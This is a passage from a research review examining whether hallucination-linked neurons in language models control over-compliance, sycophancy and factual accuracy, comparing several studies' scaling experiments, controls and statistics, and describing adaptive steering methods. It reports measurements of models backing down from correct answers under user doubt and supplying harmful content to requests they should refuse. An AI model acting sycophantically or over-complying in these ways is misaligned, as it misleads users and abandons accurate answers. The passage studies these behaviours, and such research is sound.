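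Gao and colleagues used a part of FaithEval in which the model reads a passage containing fabricated information and answers a multiple-choice question about it. A compliant reply picks the option that agrees with the passage, and a rule-based parser identifies the chosen option. FaithEval is meant to test whether models stay faithful to a supplied text, so the benchmark's correct answer is the one that Gao and colleagues treat as over-compliant. Users often want the model to follow the text. Someone who asks a model to answer from a contract or a patient's notes needs to know what the document contains, even if it is surprising, and would consider an answer that departs from it a hallucination.

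The sycophancy test uses questions from five sets covering general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The model answers, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and after another exchange the model gives a final answer. The compliance rate measures how often an initially correct answer becomes incorrect. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses a similar measure and specifies the denominator as the number of questions that the model first answered correctly. If scaling also changes which first answers are correct, compliance rates at different values of α are hard to compare, because each is calculated on a different set of questions, and the answers in one set may be easier to change than those in another. The rate also ignores wrong answers that the model corrects after the challenge. A model whose answers became less stable would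 therefore look more sycophantic, even if the user's doubt had no influence on it. Repeating the question without expressing doubt would help to separate general instability from the effect of the user's doubt.

The fourth test measures how often a model gives harmful information in reply to requests that it should refuse.

None of the four rates measures how often a model answers a plain factual question wrongly. The sycophancy test records the model's first answers, which would be enough to calculate this, but its compliance rate excludes questions the model initially got wrong.

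### Compliance rises on average

Across the tests, compliance tended to rise with α. The average slope was about 3.03 for the smaller models and about 2.40 for the larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of α, compliance rose by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones over the whole range. Full suppression, which reduces α from 1 to 0, would lower compliance by only about 3 points in the smaller models if the effect were linear.

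The difference between the slopes suggests that larger models are less sensitive, but six models from three families are too few to establish this. The number of selected neurons also varies widely, from about nine in Llama-3.1-8B to about 160 in Mistral-7B, so the same α is a much bigger intervention in some models than in others. For some models and tests, compliance falls over part of the range as α increases.

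Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a control when they tested detection, but they describe no such control for the scaling experiment. The rise in compliance could therefore be a general effect of disturbing the network. Correcting a false premise or standing by an answer may be more fragile than going along with the prompt, so disturbing random neurons might raise compliance too. A similar concern applies to other interventions. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) finds that random directions can change how often a model refuses as much as chosen directions do.

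### A replication with random neurons

Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, supplied the missing control for Gemma 3 4B. This is a self-published replication of a single model, but it reports the scaling experiment in more detail than the original. Nguyen's probe selected 38 neurons, close to the original 35 or so, and identified hallucinated answers with 76.5% accuracy. On 1,000 FaithEval questions, Nguyen scaled these neurons and eight random sets of 38. *Progress*, Nguyen's log for March 2026, gives the share of answers that agreed with the false passage:

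| Neurons scaled | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 | Slope (points per unit of α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 H-neurons | 64.2% | 66.0% | 70.5% | 2.09 |
| 38 random neurons (average of eight sets) | about 66.0% | 66.0% | about 66.1% | 0.02 |

The 95% confidence interval for the H-neuron slope runs from 1.38 to 2.83, far from the slopes of the random sets. On 687 FalseQA questions, the share of replies that accepted the false premise rose by 4.8 points between α = 0 and α = 3 (confidence interval 1.3 to 8.3), although the rise was not monotonic. *Current results*, a later summary of the same project, reports a FalseQA slope of 1.62 points per unit of α. Three random sets again had slopes close to zero. When Nguyen scored full-length replies to harmful requests, the increase in compliance was no longer statistically significant, although the replies still got worse on a more detailed scale.

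These controls make it unlikely that scaling 38 arbitrary neurons would have the same effect, but they don't show whether the H-neurons have a special role or just a larger contribution. Scaling by the same factor disturbs the network more when a neuron's normal contribution is large, and many neurons contribute so little at a given token that their contribution is still tiny when tripled. A stricter control would use random neurons from the same layers as the H-neurons, with similar CETT scores.

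Suppressing these neurons lowered the model's compliance with false passages on FaithEval by at most 1.8 points, or 18 questions in 1,000. Most of the total rise of 6.3 points came from amplifying them.

The average also does not show how few questions were affected. The model followed the passage at every value of α on 600 questions and never followed it on 262. Its behavior changed with α on only the remaining 138. On 94 of these, it moved from resisting the passage to following it, but on 32 it moved the other way. Greedy decoding would produce this kind of pattern, since an answer can flip only when the model is close to undecided. The length of the question and the number of options did not predict which answers would change.

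Nguyen also looked for a single neuron responsible for the effect. The neuron with the largest weight in the probe failed all six checks of its importance, and removing it lowered the detector's accuracy by only one percentage point. Sparse-autoencoder features were no better as targets. When Nguyen steered the model with features that detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.848, compliance changed by only 0.12 to 0.16 points per unit of α.

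### Is the common factor over-compliance?

Gao and colleagues attribute the results to over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is false or unsafe. On this view, a model that doesn't know an answer makes one up because the user asked for one, and it accepts false premises or backs down when challenged for the same reason. The best argument for this view is that scaling the neurons affected behaviour on very different tasks, even though Gao and colleagues selected them using trivia alone. The view also fits the observation that models often guess because benchmarks reward correct guesses. If it is right, suppressing H-neurons should turn some invented answers into "I don't know", but the four tests do not check this.

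The FaithEval results on Gemma 3 4B are hard to explain as simple obedience. *Current results* reproduces the prompt used for the main slope, which tells the model: "If the context conflicts with established knowledge, answer based on your own knowledge." If amplification had made the model more compliant with the user, it should have followed this instruction and rejected more of the false passages, but it accepted more of them. Nguyen concludes that the neurons seem to affect the format of the model's answers and how closely it follows the content in front of it, rather than obedience as such.

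Nguyen also tested the benchmark's standard prompt, which asks for "the exact answer only", although the parser needs the letter of an option. When Nguyen tripled the neurons' activations, compliance appeared to fall to 63.6% because the number of replies the parser could not read rose from 9 to 150. Many of these gave an option's text without its letter. Matching the text to the options recovered 140 of the 150 and raised compliance to 72.1%, above the baseline. The amplified model followed the wording of the instruction more literally, which does look like greater compliance. Nguyen made this correction only at α = 3, so the rest of the curve is uncertain. Gao and colleagues also used a rule-based parser for FaithEval, so some of the dips in their curves may have the same cause.

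The H-neurons may also respond to something other than truth or compliance. When Nguyen averaged CETT over whole replies, the scores of 36 of the 38 neurons depended more on the reply's length than on whether it was true. Length doesn't explain the FaithEval result, which depends on the chosen option, but the finding makes "over-compliance" a less obvious name for what the neurons encode.

A related difficulty is that H-neurons appear before instruction tuning, when a model is very unlikely to have developed a disposition to please users. Gao and colleagues applied their probes to the base versions of the six models, which had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The probes still ranked hallucinated answers above correct ones more often than chance on all three datasets. Gao and colleagues also compared each neuron's weights before and after instruction tuning. H-neurons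 had changed less than most, especially in Mistral-Small, where their average rank was 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the least change. Gao and colleagues suggest that training on next-token prediction rewards any fluent continuation, true or false. That would explain why the neurons already exist in base models, but a tendency to continue the text as it began is closer to Nguyen's reading than to a wish to satisfy a request.

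Other work raises doubts about whether the behaviours in the four tests share a cause. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts a model's internal activity into modules with psychological labels. In Gemma2-2B, it found that failures to refuse involved a shift towards producing procedures, whereas sycophancy involved a broad weakening of activity that the paper associates with independent judgement. The labels are open to interpretation, but the two patterns differ. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* places the signal for giving way to a challenge in attention heads, which scaling feed-forward neurons affects only indirectly. Separate mechanisms could still respond to the same neurons, so neither result rules out a shared influence, but they suggest that a rise on all four tests is weak evidence for a single disposition.

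Amplifying neurons can also make a model less compliant, depending on how researchers choose them. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) used a different procedure to select 10 neurons associated with sycophancy in Qwen3-4B. Doubling their activations raised the share of false premises that the model corrected from 44% to 72% on 50 prompts not used in the selection. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few prompts, but the share also rose on 200 prompts based on TruthfulQA, from 49% to 63%. This change is larger than the one Nguyen found on FalseQA with 38 H-neurons, and in the opposite direction. It doesn't contradict the H-neuron result, since the models and neurons are different, but it suggests that choosing neurons for their effect on a behaviour may give better control than choosing them because they predict hallucination.

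Beating random controls also does not show what an intervention does. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, removing 200 selected sparse-autoencoder features changed the model's refusals far more than removing 200 random ones. But for known subjects, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero, so the change in refusals did not reflect better judgement about when to answer. A compliance rate can mislead in the same way, because a model can stop accepting false premises without its other statements becoming more accurate.

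Cavus and colleagues found that suppressing H-neurons slightly lowered trivia accuracy, and they describe this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role. However, a change in accuracy does not replicate a change in compliance. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* found no effect on factual accuracy and suggests that the neurons' causal role may depend on the behaviour measured. Both accuracy results are compatible with Nguyen's FaithEval slope.

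Gao and colleagues write that "Simple suppression or amplification of neuron activations proves insufficient for effective control", and that the main difficulty is reducing hallucination without making the model less helpful. A constant α changes the weights in the same way whether a passage is false or accurate, and whether a user's objection is mistaken or justified. Suppression that helps a model reject a false passage could therefore also make it ignore a true one. To measure this effect, the same tests would need to include accurate passages and justified objections as well as misleading ones.

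## Whether suppressing the neurons reduces false answers

The H-neuron experiment by Gao and colleagues measured only compliance, not whether a model answers ordinary questions more accurately when its H-neurons are suppressed. Some later papers nevertheless describe it as evidence that suppression reduces factual errors. Chen and colleagues, for instance, write that Gao and colleagues showed fewer errors in factual question answering.

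Four later studies directly tested whether suppressing the neurons reduces false answers. Three used short answers or multiple-choice questions, and none found an improvement. The fourth, by Chen and colleagues, used bibliographic references and found gains in some fields and losses in others. The table shows how many percentage points the share of correct answers changed when researchers set the selected neurons to zero, and when they set random neurons to zero. It omits Vankadaru and colleagues, who report how far the output moved rather than accuracy under suppression.

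| Study | Model | Task | Neurons | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | Three models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | Trivia and five tasks with fixed options | Not stated | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Cavus and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Trivia | 9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Cavus and colleagues | MedGemma 4B | Biomedical questions | 7 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | References from memory (average of five fields) | 30 to 224 | +1.0 | −7.6 |

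### No improvement on short answers

The most precise result comes from *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, which tested Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 200 new questions from each of its six tasks. The researchers selected neurons for each task and multiplied their activations by 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 or 3, but they do not say how many neurons this involved. Setting the activations to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling them lowered it by 0.06 points. Scaling random neurons made practically no difference at any strength.

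Across three models, six tasks and 200 questions per task, a rise of 0.19 points is about seven more wrong answers in 3,600. If the test was two-sided, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.6 points. The sample was therefore large enough to make an average improvement of even half a point unlikely.

A bigger weakness is that the study counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including wrong choices in the five tasks with fixed options. Only the trivia task has free-form answers, and it makes up one-sixth of the average. A one-point improvement on trivia alone would lower the overall rate by only 0.17 points, which is within the confidence interval. The paper reports that all effects were smaller than one percentage point but does not list them by task.

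A net rate can also hide changes that cancel out. In a task with two options, every changed answer either corrects an error or creates one. If suppression changed 5% of the answers and half of those had been wrong, the hallucination rate would stay the same. The result therefore shows that suppression did not help on average, but it does not show that the neurons had no influence on individual answers.

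Some of the paper's probes ranked answers the wrong way round when applied to another task, and the paper concludes that suppressing neurons selected for the wrong subject can do harm. The same experiment undermines this warning, because suppressing such neurons raised the hallucination rate on the other tasks by only 0.01 points.

Vankadaru and colleagues found equally little effect on medical questions. They tested four models on four datasets, using 80% of the questions to choose what to change and the remaining 20% to measure the result. Instead of multiplying activations, they steered them, with a coefficient that sets the strength of the change and has no effect at zero. They tried three targets in the layer where their probe worked best:

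- the neurons with the highest CETT scores
- the first principal component, the direction along which the layer's activations vary most
- the vector between the average activations on correct and on hallucinated answers

As controls, they used random neurons, unrelated directions and a coefficient of zero.

Steering the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so the selected neurons may have had no extra influence. The paper does not make clear whether these figures are changes in the probability of a correct answer. If they are, steering the selected neurons moved that probability by about one percentage point. The figures also measure only the size of the change, so they don't show whether steering made the answers better or worse.

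Stronger steering did not help either. The log-odds of a correct answer fell by 0.0045 for each unit increase in the steering coefficient, with a confidence interval for the change from −0.033 to 0.020. For a model that is right half the time, this is a loss of about 0.1 percentage points per unit, with an interval from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.5. Vankadaru and colleagues do not state the range of coefficients they tried, so an effect at higher strengths remains possible.

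Targeted steering showed no significant advantage over the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset after correction for multiple tests. Some of these comparisons were unlikely to detect an advantage because they included few hallucinated answers. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on only 89 of 4,992 questions in the automatically generated dataset, which leaves about 18 hallucinated answers for the test. The result for the medical licensing exam is more informative because Meditron-7B answered 7,548 of those questions wrongly, which leaves about 1,500 wrong answers for the test. Targeted steering had no significant advantage there either.

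Two details make the study less conclusive about distributed signals. The first principal component alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.79, so steering along it would be a good test of whether changing many neurons together works better than changing a few. But the paper reports no separate results for either steering direction, only that detection strength did not predict the effect in any of the variants. The choice of neurons is also unclear. Taken literally, the neurons with the highest CETT scores are those that contribute most to the layer's output, whether or not they contribute more to false answers than to true ones.

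Cavus and colleagues found that suppressing the neurons slightly reduced accuracy. They used 500 questions and five random seeds for each condition. A rule-based judge checked each reply for the correct answer and counted refusals as wrong. The table shows accuracy.

| Model and task | Suppressed (α = 0) | Unmodified (α = 1) | Doubled (α = 2) | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
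| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

If H-neurons caused hallucination, suppressing them should raise accuracy and amplifying them should lower it. Instead, both interventions lowered accuracy in both models, which is weak support for the causal role that Cavus and colleagues claim. A simpler explanation is that training leaves activations near values that work well, so changing them in either direction does some damage. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for a general loss of ability and cannot rule it out.

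The random baseline for MedGemma also casts doubt on the result. Zeroing seven random neurons out of 348,160 raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as zeroing the selected neurons lowered it. There is no obvious reason why this would improve the model's knowledge of medicine, so differences of one or two points in this test may well be noise.

The reported significance may also be too strong. Cavus and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose result changed. A loss of 0.9 points on 500 questions is four or five answers. Even if no other answers changed, an exact test would give a p-value of at least 0.06. The reported value of 0.026 therefore probably comes from treating the five seeds as 2,500 separate answers. If each seed repeats the same questions, those answers are not independent and the true p-value is higher.

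### Mixed results for citations

Chen and colleagues scaled the citation neurons they had found in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and had the model write new reference lists. They used ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt, so each condition produced about 100 references. They checked every field against the same catalogue and web searches as before. The table shows the accuracy of the field whose neurons they scaled.

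| Field | Neurons | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | Random neurons, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 82.8% | 76.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 23.7% | 24.2% | 17.5% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 46.5% | 44.3% | 48.5% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 35.1% | 41.1% | 41.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 55.2% | 57.3% | 54.6% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

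Full suppression raised accuracy by 6.5 points for titles and 6.2 for authors, barely changed it for DOIs, and lowered it by 2.0 points for years and 6.1 for venues. The claim in the paper's abstract that suppression "improves performance across fields" therefore overstates the result.

Even the two clear gains depend on only a few references. The author list was correct for 17 of 97 references without the intervention and 23 of 97 with it. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 18, and the interval for titles is about the same. Both intervals would be wider if they took into account that references in the same list are not independent.

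Chen and colleagues tested significance with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, treating the five fields as five pairs. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2⁵, or 0.031, which they report for amplification at α = 4. When they compared suppression with random neurons, they dropped the venue field as a tie and got a p-value of 0.062. That is 1/2⁴, the smallest possible value for four pairs, so this comparison could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. They do not report a test of suppression against the unmodified model, but applying the same method to the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.31.

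The comparison with random neurons overstates the benefit of suppressing the citation neurons. On average, accuracy was 8.6 points higher with the citation neurons suppressed than with random neurons suppressed. Compared with the unmodified model, suppressing the citation neurons raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, while suppressing random neurons lowered it by 7.6 points.

The amount of damage from suppressing random neurons is surprising. The largest set contained 224 of 1.77 million neurons, and when Nguyen scaled a similar share of random neurons in Gemma 3 4B, it had almost no effect. A reference list may be easy to disrupt because an early change affects everything the model writes afterwards. The published results don't show whether suppressing the citation neurons causes the same general disruption but also has a real benefit that offsets it, or whether those neurons matter less to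 the model's output than random ones do.

The effects were not specific to the targeted fields either. Suppressing the year neurons improved accuracy on every field except the year, with gains of 1.5 to 5.7 points. Suppressing the title neurons raised year accuracy by 6.0 points. Across all five sets of neurons, the targeted fields gained 1.0 point on average and the other fields 0.3 points. The probes had suggested a much stronger separation, since a probe for one field was almost useless for the others.

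The task may explain some of these changes. In question answering, the question stays the same before and after the intervention, but here the model may cite different papers. If the intervention leads it to list better-known papers, accuracy can rise in every field without the model recalling any paper more accurately. Chen and colleagues found that title accuracy ranged from almost zero to over 90% across their 50 topics, so the choice of papers could easily matter more than the intervention. Comparing only papers that the model cites both with and without suppression would separate the two effects.

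### Amplification has larger effects than suppression

Doubling the activations of the citation neurons lowered accuracy in all five targeted fields, by 4.9 points on average, while suppressing them raised it by 1.0. Quadrupling the activations also lowered accuracy in every field, by 25.5 points on average. Doubling is the fairer comparison with suppression because both change α by the same amount, whereas quadrupling changes it by three times as much.

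Chen and colleagues zeroed random neurons but did not amplify random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss from amplification comes from general disturbance to the model. General disturbance probably explains most of the loss for the title neurons, because amplifying them at α = 4 reduced accuracy to 4.7% for titles, 0% for authors and 2.4% for DOIs. The output still followed the required format in 99% of cases across the amplification conditions, so the model could write well-formed references but had largely lost the ability to write correct ones.

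The DOI neurons provide better evidence of a specific effect. Quadrupling their activations lowered DOI accuracy by 16.5 points but raised accuracy in the other four fields by between 4.1 and 11.4 points. General damage to the model would not explain this combination. However, the 11.4-point gain for venues is larger than any gain from suppression, and the selection procedure gives no reason to expect that amplifying DOI neurons would help with venues. Unexpected changes of this size make it harder to draw conclusions from the 6.5-point gain for titles.

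Suppressing a neuron may not reduce false answers, even if amplifying it increases them. A neuron can disrupt recall when its activation is far above normal and still play no part in the errors the model makes at normal activations. Amplification shows that the model responds to the neuron, but showing that the neuron contributes to existing errors requires suppressing it and finding that some of them disappear.

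### Why neurons can predict errors without controlling them

An intervention can change a probe's output without changing the model's answers. *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that shows how this can happen. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one entry of the residual-stream vector, rather than one unit of a feed-forward layer. The method targets the 50 entries in a single layer with the largest probe weights in the direction of hallucination. Each entry's threshold is the value it stayed below on 80% of correct answers. During generation, the method removes up to 90% of the amount by which an entry exceeds its threshold, but only when the probe puts the chance of hallucination above 45%.

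The paper's main measure of success is selectivity, the drop in the probe's confidence on hallucinated examples divided by the change on correct ones. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, the probe's average confidence fell from 0.770 to 0.752 on hallucinated examples and from 0.149 to 0.146 on correct ones, a selectivity of 5.94. Yocam and colleagues take this as confirmation that the chosen entries are the source of the hallucination signal. But the probe that measured the drop also selected the entries. Its score is a weighted sum, so lowering an entry with a positive weight lowers the score. The drop is larger on hallucinated examples because the entries exceed their thresholds more often on those examples, which is also why the probe gave them positive weights.

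The effect on answers was much less clear. On 100 TruthfulQA questions where the model ranks a set of options by probability, Llama 3 8B went from 29 correct to 33. OPT-125M and Phi-3-mini, two smaller models, each got one fewer right. Yocam and colleagues also say that the method improves accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points in all three models, but these figures appear to refer to the probe's accuracy at classifying answers.

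A probe may also detect something that accompanies errors without causing them, such as question type in the medical datasets of Vankadaru and colleagues. Changing the neurons that encode it might make the model's internal state on an exam question more like its state on an easier one, but it would not give the model the information it needs to answer correctly.

Missing knowledge limits any intervention of this kind. Suppressing the neurons can correct a false answer only if the model already gives the right one a fairly high probability. Otherwise, the model will probably invent another answer or abstain.

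The usual selection procedure makes this problem worse. Gao and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues take their examples of hallucination from questions that the model always gets wrong, where it is least likely to have the right answer available. Both studies discard the questions that the model sometimes gets right, where a small change would have the best chance of helping. Selecting neurons by comparing wrong and right replies to the same question might therefore give better targets for intervention, even if the resulting probe were less accurate.

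This would also help to reconcile the compliance results with the accuracy results. A model that describes where whales lay their eggs probably has the information to reject the premise, so a slight change in how readily it goes along with the question could be enough to change the reply. The same change would make little difference to the accuracy of answers to plain factual questions, which have no false premise to reject. H-neurons could therefore influence compliance, as Gao and colleagues report, without being useful for improving factual accuracy.

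### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

The studies conflict less than their abstracts suggest, because the average gain that Chen and colleagues found for citations is small and uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. But the experiments differ in several ways that could hide a benefit in some of them or create an apparent one in others.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* suggests that redundancy explains its null result. If many neurons push the model towards the same false answer, removing a few leaves most of the effect in place. Suppose that 500 neurons contribute equally and their activations rise and fall together. A probe may need only one of them to predict the error, but setting nine to zero removes less than 2% of their combined effect.

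The readable signal is redundant. In the detection tests of Vankadaru and colleagues, about 300 random neurons, only 2% to 3% of a layer, performed as well as selected ones. Suppressing any one such set therefore leaves many others that carry the same information. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which ranks neurons at the last token of the prompt, reports a similar pattern.

Some of these neurons may carry the signal without influencing the answer, in which case suppressing the whole group would achieve no more than suppressing a few. None of the four studies suppressed a selected neuron together with its near-duplicates, so the redundancy explanation is untested. It is also hard to reconcile with the compliance results. Tripling the activations of 38 neurons shifted the FaithEval results in Gemma 3 4B by several points, which should not have happened if a few dozen neurons were too small a part of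 the network to matter.

The null result in medicine could be due to intervening in a single layer. Vankadaru and colleagues changed only layer 10, 14, 15 or 17, depending on the model, and later layers may have restored the original answer. They say that intervening in several layers might work better. However, the other studies selected neurons from the whole network. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* still found no effect, and Cavus and colleagues found a loss, so intervening across layers is not enough to produce a benefit.

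The answer format probably matters, but it does not separate the successes from the failures. A small shift in probability can change the text at many more points in a long free reply than in a multiple-choice answer, which might explain why the citation results vary so much more than the others. But Cavus and colleagues also used free answers and found no improvement, while Nguyen found a clear change in compliance on multiple-choice questions. Free generation makes it easier for an intervention to change the output, but the changes do not necessarily make it more accurate.

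The number of neurons does not explain the pattern either. Nine neurons make up 0.003% of Gemma 3 4B, a larger share than the 30 DOI neurons make up of Qwen2.5-32B. In the citation experiment, larger sets were not more effective. Suppressing 78 author neurons raised author accuracy about as much as suppressing 224 title neurons raised title accuracy, while suppressing 129 year neurons lowered year accuracy. Model size is also a poor explanation. Qwen2.5-32B is the largest model in these tests, but Gao and colleagues found that scaling H-neurons had weaker effects on compliance in larger models.

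The kind of neuron suppressed may matter more than the number. Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues suppressed only neurons with positive weights, which contribute more when an answer is false. Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with weights of either sign, and suppressing those with negative weights could easily reduce accuracy. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* also defines its neurons as those with non-zero weights and does not mention removing the negative ones. Vankadaru and colleagues rank neurons for detection by how well they separate the two classes, regardless of which class has the higher activation. If their intervention used a similar set, changing all the neurons' activations in the same direction could have produced opposing effects.

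The studies also chose the penalty differently. Gao and colleagues checked trivia performance under suppression when choosing it, to avoid selecting neurons that the model needs. Neither of the other studies did this. Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty, and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* chose the one that gave the best detection. Repeating the accuracy tests with only positive-weight neurons, selected using the same trivia check, would show whether these choices explain the lack of improvement. The final measurement would need a separate set of questions.

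Small samples limit both the positive result and some of the negative ones. Chen and colleagues would have needed about 660 independent references per condition, rather than about 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Among the negative results, some of the medical comparisons were too small to detect even a substantial benefit. The six-task experiment was large enough to detect a small average change, but not to rule out a modest improvement on trivia alone.

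## Methods that choose neurons anew for each input

Fixed scaling multiplies the same neurons by the same factor for every input, while adaptive methods choose the location, direction or strength of the change each time. Few adaptive methods target neurons; more target attention heads, where the reported gains are also larger.

### Why a fixed set may fail

A fixed set may miss the part of the model that matters for a particular question. Cavus and colleagues selected separate sets of neurons using trivia, search-engine and biomedical questions, and found no neuron common to all three. This is weak evidence, because their selection method chooses arbitrarily among neurons with similar activity. In *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about attention heads. Earlier methods rank heads by their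 average score over a whole dataset, so a head that matters a great deal for a few questions can be left out.

A fixed intervention also acts on answers that were already right. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and suppressing some neurons repairs 10% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. The model gains 20 correct answers and loses 40. An adaptive method could avoid most of this loss if it could identify the right answers and leave them alone.

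### SADI: changes in proportion to the activation

SADI, short for semantics-adaptive dynamic intervention, is an early attempt to make the change depend on the input. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, run the model on pairs of texts that contain the same question, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. They record the activations at the last token of each text and average the differences over all pairs. A mask, M, then assigns 1 to the K units with the largest average difference and 0 to the rest. When the model answers a new question, SADI changes its activations A to

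A′ = A + δ (A ⊙ M)

where δ sets the strength. Wang and colleagues tried this separately on feed-forward neurons, attention heads and hidden states (the residual stream).

SADI scales a selected neuron's activation by the same factor on every input, so only the amount added varies. If δ = 1 and the neuron has an activation of 2 on one question and 0.5 on another, SADI adds 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, doubling both activations. The mask stays the same for every question in a task. For neurons, SADI is therefore almost identical to fixed scaling with α = 1 + δ. The only difference is that the published algorithm takes A from an unmodified run of the model, which can matter slightly when several layers change at once. Taken literally, the formula amplifies neurons that are more active on correct answers, whereas the H-neuron experiments suppress neurons that contribute more to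 false answers.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, the neuron variant raised average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests from 64.9% to 67.2%. About two-thirds of that gain came from COPA, a test of cause and effect, where accuracy rose by 11.4 points, compared with an average of 0.9 points on the other six tests. On TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers, the share that exactly matched a reference answer rose from 41.6% to 43.5%. Intervening on attention heads instead worked better on most tests, with an average of 70.1% on the multiple-choice tests and 44.0% on TriviaQA.

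The hidden-state variant's effect on TruthfulQA depended heavily on the answer format. In the multiple-choice version, the MC1 score rose from 33.4% to 67.1%. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the best answer a higher probability than any false one. But when the model wrote its own answers, the share judged truthful fell from 66.8% to 35.1%.

Wang and colleagues also ran controls for the attention-head variant. On TriviaQA, scaling random heads gave 42.9%, so random heads produced more than half of the gain that the selected heads did. Adding a fixed vector instead of scaling gave 41.5%, practically the same as no intervention. They do not report these controls for neurons. They found that the best values of K and δ differ greatly between tasks, so a user needs labelled examples from each task.

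Liao and colleagues independently tested SADI on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but did not say which variant they used. SADI raised the combined TruthfulQA score for free-text answers from 62.0% to 75.2%, and MC1 from 39.1% to 43.1%. Separately, they applied the same general truthfulness direction to heads chosen by different methods. The combined score was 66.2% with SADI's heads and 65.8% with random heads. SADI's overall benefit therefore seems to carry over to another model, but its rule for choosing heads may add very little.

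### LLM-CAS: learning which perturbation to apply

*LLM-CAS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate program, called an agent, to choose a perturbation for each question. The agent tries a perturbation, receives a reward that depends on the model's new answer, and learns to choose perturbations that bring higher rewards. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

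Before each choice, the agent receives four pieces of information:

- a vector that represents the question
- scores for the hallucination, relevance and fluency of the model's unmodified answer
- the best scores so far on this question
- the number of attempts so far

The agent then makes its choice at two levels. At the higher level, it picks a group of neurons thought to share a function, such as language processing. At the lower level, it picks the type of change to make to that group (such as adding noise, setting activations to zero or scaling them) and the size of the change. Each level has one small network that makes the choice and another that estimates the future reward. Zhang and colleagues train these networks with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update.

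A mask determines which neurons within the group change. During training, the method learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each neuron, and a penalty keeps most of these weights small. For each new question, it also estimates how much each neuron affects the output, with techniques such as integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. It rescales the absolute values of these estimates to between 0 and 1 and multiplies them by the learned weights to get the mask values. A neuron with a learned weight near zero hardly changes, however important it is for the question, so training limits which neurons the method can choose each time.

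The reward for each attempt is

R = w_h ΔH + w_r ΔR + w_f ΔF + bonus

Here ΔH is the fall in the hallucination score compared with the unmodified answer, ΔR and ΔF are the changes in relevance and fluency, and the w's are their weights. The bonus encourages the agent to try new perturbations, especially when the current one has not reduced hallucination. On multiple-choice questions, the reward depends on whether the model picks the correct option. For free text, the scores come mainly from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the same family and size as the main model tested. If both models have learned the same false claims, the agent may be rewarded for false answers.

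Each perturbation lasts for one attempt at an answer, and the agent can then try another on the same question. All four networks and the learned part of the mask must first be trained on questions that the model answered wrongly.

The table compares LLM-CAS with earlier methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. CAA, or contrastive activation addition, adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. The figures for CAA and SADI come from Wang and colleagues. The model must choose the better of two story endings in StoryCloze, identify the sentiment of a film review in SST-2, answer a yes-or-no question in BoolQ, and choose the noun that fits a sentence in Winogrande.

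| Test | Format | No intervention | CAA | SADI, neurons | SADI, heads | LLM-CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | Multiple choice | 65.1 | 74.7 | 67.6 | 79.8 | 76.0 |
| SST-2 | Multiple choice | 88.6 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| BoolQ | Multiple choice | 70.5 | 75.0 | 70.4 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Winogrande | Multiple choice | 50.9 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | Multiple choice | 33.4 | 34.0 | 34.9 | 35.9 | 35.5 |
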